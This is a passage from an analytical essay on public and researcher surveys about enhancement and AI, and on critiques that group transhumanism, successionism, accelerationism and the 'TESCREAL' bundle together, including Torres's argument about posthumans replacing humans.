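People were much keener on treatment than on enhancement, though the questions were worded differently. In 2018 Pew asked whether each use of gene editing was an appropriate use of medical technology. In 2021 it asked whether people favoured brain chips for paralysis, but for chips that speed up thinking it asked whether widespread use would be a good idea for society. On that last question, 56% said it would be a bad idea and 31% weren't sure. Only 20% said they would want such a chip themselves.

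Wording can greatly affect poll results. In 2018, 60% of Americans thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to reduce its lifetime risk of serious disease. In 2021, when Pew asked whether widespread editing for much the same purpose would be good for society, 30% said yes, 30% said no and 39% weren't sure. Opinion may have shifted in three years, but much of the difference is probably because the 2021 poll made it easier to answer "not sure".

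Attitudes also vary between countries. In a Pew survey of adults in 20 places in 2019 and 2020, 64% of those in India supported gene editing to raise intelligence, compared with a median of 14% across all 20 places.

People may also use a technology that they would hesitate to endorse. In a survey published in Science in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked 6,823 Americans how likely they would be to use a free and safe service to improve their child's chance of attending a top-100 college. For gene editing, 28% said they were more likely than not to use it, compared with 38% for embryo screening and 68% for a test-preparation course. Being willing to use gene editing or embryo screening to help a child get into a good college doesn't make someone a transhumanist.

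A 2013 Pew survey came closer to measuring transhumanist hopes by asking 2,012 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed aging and let them live to at least 120. Of those asked, 38% said yes and 56% said no. The survey is old, and 120 is modest by transhumanist standards, but the result suggests that most Americans did not then share the movement's central wish for longer life.

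### Surveys on AI

Polls best measure support for accelerationism when they make people choose between speed and caution. Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults to make this choice in spring 2025, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Some of the 9% may only have wanted to stay ahead of China, so the share who hold accelerationist views could be smaller.

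Surveys on AI replacing humans are less direct. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. People who would ban such an AI presumably don't want it to replace humans. But we can't assume that everyone else does, since a person may want a superintelligent AI that cures diseases and obeys people.

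Torres goes much further, and says that approximately 8.3 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people do not want AI to take over. The figure is rhetorical rather than measured, but the surveys suggest that most people do hold this view, at least in the United States.

AI researchers' views matter disproportionately here because they could build a successor to humanity without the public's support. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This forecast doesn't show whether respondents would welcome or dread that outcome. But 70% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority than it did, which suggests that indifference to human survival is not widespread among them.

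Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in 2024 about AI with subjective experience. The median estimate was a 25% chance that such AI would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The researchers were divided about whether anyone should create it. The survey doesn't measure support for successionism, because someone could want to create conscious AIs and protect them from harm without wanting to leave them the planet.

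None of these surveys gives a reliable figure for how many AI researchers would accept AI replacing humanity. A good survey question would separate preference from prediction, for example by asking whether it would be good or bad for conscious AIs to replace humans eventually if nobody died early. The survey would also need a representative sample, including the many researchers who never discuss the subject in public.

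Anecdotes don't show how widely a view is held. Torres reports that Jaron Lanier has said some people in AI avoid having a "bio baby" because they fear it would attach them to the biological world. If so, they take the idea very seriously, but we don't know how many there are. Attendance at events such as Faggella's symposiums on a worthy successor doesn't measure support either, because critics and curious people also go. Counting the people who put "e/acc" in their profiles would have a similar problem, because they want such different things.

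## How the views came to be treated as one, and whether they should be

Critics who treat these views as one movement usually know that its supposed members disagree. They think the disagreements matter less than the friends, funders and assumptions about the future that the members share. Some critics also say the members share a willingness to let ordinary humans disappear.

### The case for grouping them

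The same people often appear in the histories of these views. In the 1990s More, Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, and they have argued with one another ever since. Moravec belongs to the history of both transhumanism and successionism, because he wanted people to be free to upload themselves and didn't mind if machines displaced everyone else. Prisco, an extropian since the 1990s, later praised e/acc.

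The funding overlaps too. Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's research institute and was an early investor in DeepMind, whose founders got to know him through the institute's annual conference. Musk also invested in DeepMind, then helped found both OpenAI and Neuralink. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has invested in Anthropic and also paid for research into the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky is the best-known opponent of superintelligence, but Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

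People in this network also argue from shared assumptions. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan gives the example of Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who disagree about whether to stop AI research. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and the right to criticise those in power.

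One of these assumptions makes it easier to move from transhumanism to successionism. A woman who expects to survive as software already believes that a mind doesn't need neurons, so she can't reject an AI heir just because it runs on silicon. She can still reject it because she wants to be the one who survives. But if she cared less about her own survival, she could end up close to Moravec's view.

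### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Torres had once been a longtermist but came to think the idea deeply harmful. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, the movement around More;
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
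- cosmism, which Brennan considers nearly the same as extropianism;
- rationalism, meaning the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better;
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to work out how to do the most good;
- longtermism, the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

The acronym TESCREAL has no letter for accelerationism or successionism. But Torres thinks e/acc and effective altruism offer much the same vision of the future, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

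Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal First Monday in April 2024. It is mainly about why AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They trace this goal to the British and American eugenics movement. They also think it is a strange goal for engineers, because nobody can properly test a system for safety without a definition of what it is supposed to do. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

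Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve populations by influencing who had children. Later in the twentieth century, second-wave eugenicists hoped to use genetic technology and leave the decisions to parents. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this tradition and argue that the other TESCREAL ideologies developed around it in overlapping communities. They believe that the tradition also passed on racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people, which still affect whom AI systems harm.

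Some evidence supports this lineage. Huxley proposed the name "transhumanism" before he became president of the British Eugenics Society, a post he held from 1959 to 1962, according to the University of Fribourg. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for the email and repudiated it in 2023.

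But people who hold an idea today don't necessarily share the beliefs of those who originated it. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher did much to create modern statistics, and all three were eugenicists. A pollster can use their methods without sharing their politics. Critics of embryo selection have a stronger case for a link with eugenics, because the companies involved rank possible children by predicted traits.

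Eugenics is also a poor explanation of why companies pursue AGI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no obvious connection to the Extropians, has the same goal. A machine that could do most paid work would be worth an enormous amount, and investors can see that without knowing Huxley's ideas. The network around Yudkowsky better explains how AGI research got its first funding, when few respectable investors would back it, than why so many companies pursue AGI today.

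According to Globaia's simplified guide to the paper, not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views described. On this reading, Gebru and Torres are making a claim that historians could test about the ideas behind the race for AGI. Torres later made a broader claim, writing in October 2026 that TESCREAL is just a name for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview.

### Guilt by association

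Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, replied in 2023, before the paper appeared. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, they called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. They objected to guilt by association, in which a critic holds the rest of a group responsible for something shameful one member said.

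They also pointed out that transhumanism has a left-wing history. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, both on the left, imagined babies grown outside the womb and brains living on in mechanical bodies. Hughes himself wants governments to make enhancement safe and available to everyone. This history is a good reply to anyone who thinks transhumanists must be libertarians or friends of billionaires, but a weaker reply to the charge of eugenics, because many British socialists of that period were also eugenicists.

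Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist, though the acronym implies that he is a close ally of theirs.

Grouping people by their hopes for the distant future can also hide what they want now. Torres places both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the TESCREAL movement. But according to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so agrees with Yudkowsky and disagrees with Andreessen on the most urgent question.

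### Torres on coexistence and replacement

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" makes successionists look like the only people in Silicon Valley who are content for humans to disappear. Torres thinks many others want a similar result, but hope to reach it by building an aligned superintelligence that will help them merge with machines or upload themselves. In Torres's view, their dispute with successionists is about whether transformed humans or newly built AIs should take our place.

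Torres names Altman as an example, because he has called for a merge and signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve customers' brains so that someone can digitise them later. People like Altman may not want ordinary humans to die out. Torres therefore distinguishes two positions. On the "coexistence view", we should create or become posthumans, and ordinary humans should live on beside them. On the "replacement view", posthumans should take the place of ordinary humans. Torres argues that the first would lead to the second whether or not anyone wanted it to:

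- Posthumans would be far more capable than ordinary humans and would run the world.
- Ordinary humans would then have nothing to offer that posthumans needed.
- They would still use land, energy and materials that posthumans could put to better use.
- Rulers don't long keep beings who are useless and in the way.
- So ordinary humans would soon disappear.

The first premise is true only of some posthumans. Bostrom's healthy 170-year-old with an ordinary mind is posthuman but has no special power over anyone, and even a million people like her would not rule the world. The premise is much more plausible for a population of uploads that think a thousand times faster than we do. Torres's argument is therefore a reason to fear the most radical transhumanist hopes, but it gives us little reason to fear a treatment for aging.

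The third premise is true, but the amounts involved are small. Torres describes posthumans who live in computer simulations powered by swarms of solar collectors around stars. They could leave us all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and give up very little energy, as in Shulman and Bostrom's division of resources between AIs and humans. The danger would be greater earlier, while posthumans still depended on the Earth's land and power stations.

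The fourth premise is the weakest. Families and governments support many people who can't work, and most people would be horrified by the suggestion that they stop. But people have also driven others off land they wanted. The decline of working horses is a closer comparison. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Owners bred fewer of them, without setting out to exterminate them, and the horses that remained increasingly depended on people's affection. Humans have advantages that horses lacked, such as votes, property and the ability to object, but those would protect us only as long as posthumans respected them.

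Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, answers the argument as a whole in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He points out that new forms of life often leave older ones in place. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds prospered alongside mammals. This shows that replacement isn't inevitable, though Torres comes close to saying it is. But his examples are broad groups that live in very different ways, and many microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen now survive only in places such as mud and animals' guts. Our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, all disappeared after modern humans spread.

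The difference between transformed humans and newly built AIs matters for the safety of ordinary humans, though Torres plays it down. The first people to become posthuman would have parents, friends and perhaps children who were still ordinary humans, so they would have personal reasons to protect ordinary humans that an AI built from scratch might lack. Those ties could weaken over the centuries, so ordinary humans would be unwise to rely on them alone.

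Ordinary humans might also disappear because nobody wanted to remain unmodified. If enhancement were safe and cheap, the last unmodified person might die of old age among posthuman grandchildren. Torres would call this extinction, since *Homo sapiens* would be gone. Most transhumanists would say nobody had lost anything. They disagree about what has to carry over from humans to posthumans, and biology can't settle that. The change would be less voluntary than it looks if parents enhanced their children only out of fear that unenhanced children would never find work.

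"Coexistence" can also mean very different things. In 1929 Bernal imagined that the more advanced part of humanity might leave for space and keep the Earth as "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants never noticed. Ordinary humans would survive there but have no say in their future. Supporters of coexistence should explain what rights ordinary humans would have and who would enforce them.

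Torres's argument is a forecast. Rejecting it does not make someone in favour of extinction, even if the forecast proves correct, just as a minister who approves a motorway she believes will be safe does not want anyone to die on it.

### Kirsch and Becker

In his 2023 book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, the poet and critic Adam Kirsch made the group wider by putting transhumanists together with "Anthropocene antihumanists", who think the planet would be better off without us. These antihumanists include Patricia MacCormack, an Australian philosopher who wants everyone to stop having children for the sake of other species, and David Benatar, a South African philosopher who thinks coming into existence harms people. Kirsch argues that both groups expect humanity's reign on Earth to end soon and think we should welcome this.

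According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Kirsch makes his case by surveying one thinker after another and presenting carefully chosen quotations, mostly without comment. The reviewer finds this persuasive for MacCormack but thinks Kirsch stretches his idea too far elsewhere. Kirsch includes philosophers who want us to stop treating animals and objects as inferior but do not want humans to die out. He also takes the popularity of Richard Powers's novel *The Overstory*, in which some characters think trees superior to people, as a sign that readers are embracing antihumanism.

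Transhumanism also fits awkwardly, because the wish to exceed human limits is itself very human. Kirsch calculates that an AI as intelligent as Einstein but a million times faster could do about 2,739 years of Einstein's thinking in a day, and asks what reason we would then have to go on existing. The reviewer says transhumanists would answer that we would have none and should discontinue humanity. That is a successionist's answer, and the reviewer is wrong to attribute it to Kurzweil. The review quotes him at length, and he says he wants people to live as long as they like.

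Ćirković calls Kirsch's parallel between transhumanism and antihumanism a false symmetry. If antihumanists got their way, nobody would be left to make choices, whereas transhumanists want people to have more of them. He also distinguishes between humanity vanishing and humanity turning into something that keeps its knowledge and values. He places transhumanism close to ordinary humanism, and antihumanism far from both.

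This is convincing about Bostrom and More, but Ćirković makes his task too easy. He defines transhumanism as any thought or action based on the assumption that the human condition is not fixed and that knowledge can improve it. By that definition most doctors are transhumanists. He also says that most living transhumanists don't regard the extinction of ordinary humans as desirable, which is probably true, but he cites no survey. And he quotes Hanson's claim that AIs are our descendants to dismiss fears about AI. This weakens his case for distinguishing transhumanism from antihumanism, because it blurs the difference between becoming posthuman and leaving the world to machines.

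Ćirković reviewed Kirsch together with *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science journalist with a background in physics. Becker groups transhumanists, effective altruists, longtermists and supporters of space settlement together because they share a faith that technology can solve our problems. His main objection is that their plans won't work. For example, he argues that even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were approaching, people would be safer on Earth than in the kind of Mars base Musk wants to build. He writes that "Technology can't heal the world" and considers humanity's greatest problems to be social.

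Ćirković's review is openly hostile, and some of its criticisms are unfair. He says Becker contradicts himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while wanting to regulate the companies trying to build it, but a company can waste money, use up electricity and mislead the public while pursuing something impossible. The more serious problem with Becker's grouping is that people who share a faith in technology can want to use it for opposite purposes. Musk wants to settle Mars so that humans survive, while Land expected technology to end humanity.

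### Religious and populist critics

Some critics group these views because they reject all of them for the same reason. The Catholic Church has addressed transhumanism and posthumanism in several recent documents, including Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). A believer who thinks God gave humans their nature and its limits may object equally to uploading, radical enhancement and replacement by AI, and so may consider the differences among them unimportant. But not all religious people share this objection, as the Mormon Transhumanist Association shows.

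Other critics argue that the views resemble a religion. The Social Science Research Council presents Moravec and Kurzweil as sharing one techno-utopian dream, in which upheaval precedes a new Eden, much as in Jewish and Christian prophecy. The resemblance is real, but Kurzweil expects to live in this Eden, while Moravec was prepared for humanity to come to an end. Brennan adds that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in doing so.

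On the populist right, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, made the writer Joe Allen the transhumanism editor of his show *War Room*. Bannon also wrote the foreword to Allen's 2023 book *Dark Aeon*, whose subtitle is "Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity". Allen has described transhumanism as the merger of humans with machines, beginning with smartphones and moving on to implants. That description includes nearly everyone who uses a smartphone, though most of them presumably aren't trying to merge with machines.

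Populists' alliances are less tidy than Allen's subtitle implies. In October 2025 Bannon signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. The Future of Life Institute, which Gebru has criticised as longtermist, organised the call. Bannon and the institute disagree about a great deal, but they could work together because the statement covered only superintelligence.

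### The classification in Wikipedia

A reader who looks these views up may find them treated as one. In 2024, Wikipedia's article "Posthumanism" listed "AI takeover" as a variant of transhumanism in which AIs replace humans instead of enhancing them, and named Land as a supporter. It also listed voluntary human extinction as a branch of posthumanism. Editors have since removed Land and voluntary extinction from the list, but a recent version still calls AI takeover a variant of transhumanism.

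Calling an AI takeover a variant of transhumanism is a mistake. A takeover is an event, which people can predict without wanting it. And transhumanists want to enhance people, but in this "variant" nobody is enhanced. The article does quote Hughes on how often people confuse transhumanism with posthumanism.

### Where the groupings go wrong

People who merge these views often mistake a forecast for a wish. Torres uses Amodei as an example of a "pro-extinctionist" who is not a successionist, and quotes a remark about uploads from Amodei's list of things that could go wrong. Torres adds that the risks are ones "we'll need to overcome" because transcendence is the final goal, but Amodei does not say this. Torres also concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. That leaves a prediction that it would die out if people did the things Amodei thinks may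 become possible.

Critics also mistake a means for an end. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* calls Neuralink's work extinctionism "in an obvious and undeniable sense", because merging brains with AI would move us towards a world run by posthumans. Musk does hope for that kind of merger. But a man with ALS may get an implant just so that he can talk to his wife, and even Musk chose implants as a way to keep humans from being displaced.

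People in the same network can hold different beliefs, which is easy to overlook. Some effective altruists donate to buy malaria nets and have no interest in uploading, but attend the same conferences as people who are interested in it. They have been astonished to hear themselves described as part of a eugenic conspiracy. The *Truthdig* article makes a similar mistake about e/acc. It quotes the investor Garry Tan as saying that e/acc means more humans as well as more AIs, then suggests that this may be marketing because Verdon has said something different. A simpler explanation is that Tan and Verdon disagree.

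### What the groupings get right

*Truthdig* makes a stronger point about the word "humanity". Most people who hear that we must prevent human extinction think of *Homo sapiens*. Many transhumanists and longtermists also count posthuman descendants as part of humanity, so by their definition our species could end without human extinction. The article calls this a "sneaky move", which is unfair to its main example, the philosopher Toby Ord. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord says openly that reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond the humanity of today. But a voter or politician who hears only the slogan could easily end up supporting a goal they don't share.

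The groupings also show how few people have been making these choices. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Altman have argued for years about which posthuman future to aim for and how to reach it safely. Their circles have given much less attention to whether to aim for one at all, and most of the people it would affect have never been asked. A first question to ask about an AI company's promise to protect humanity could be whether it includes people who would rather stay as they are.
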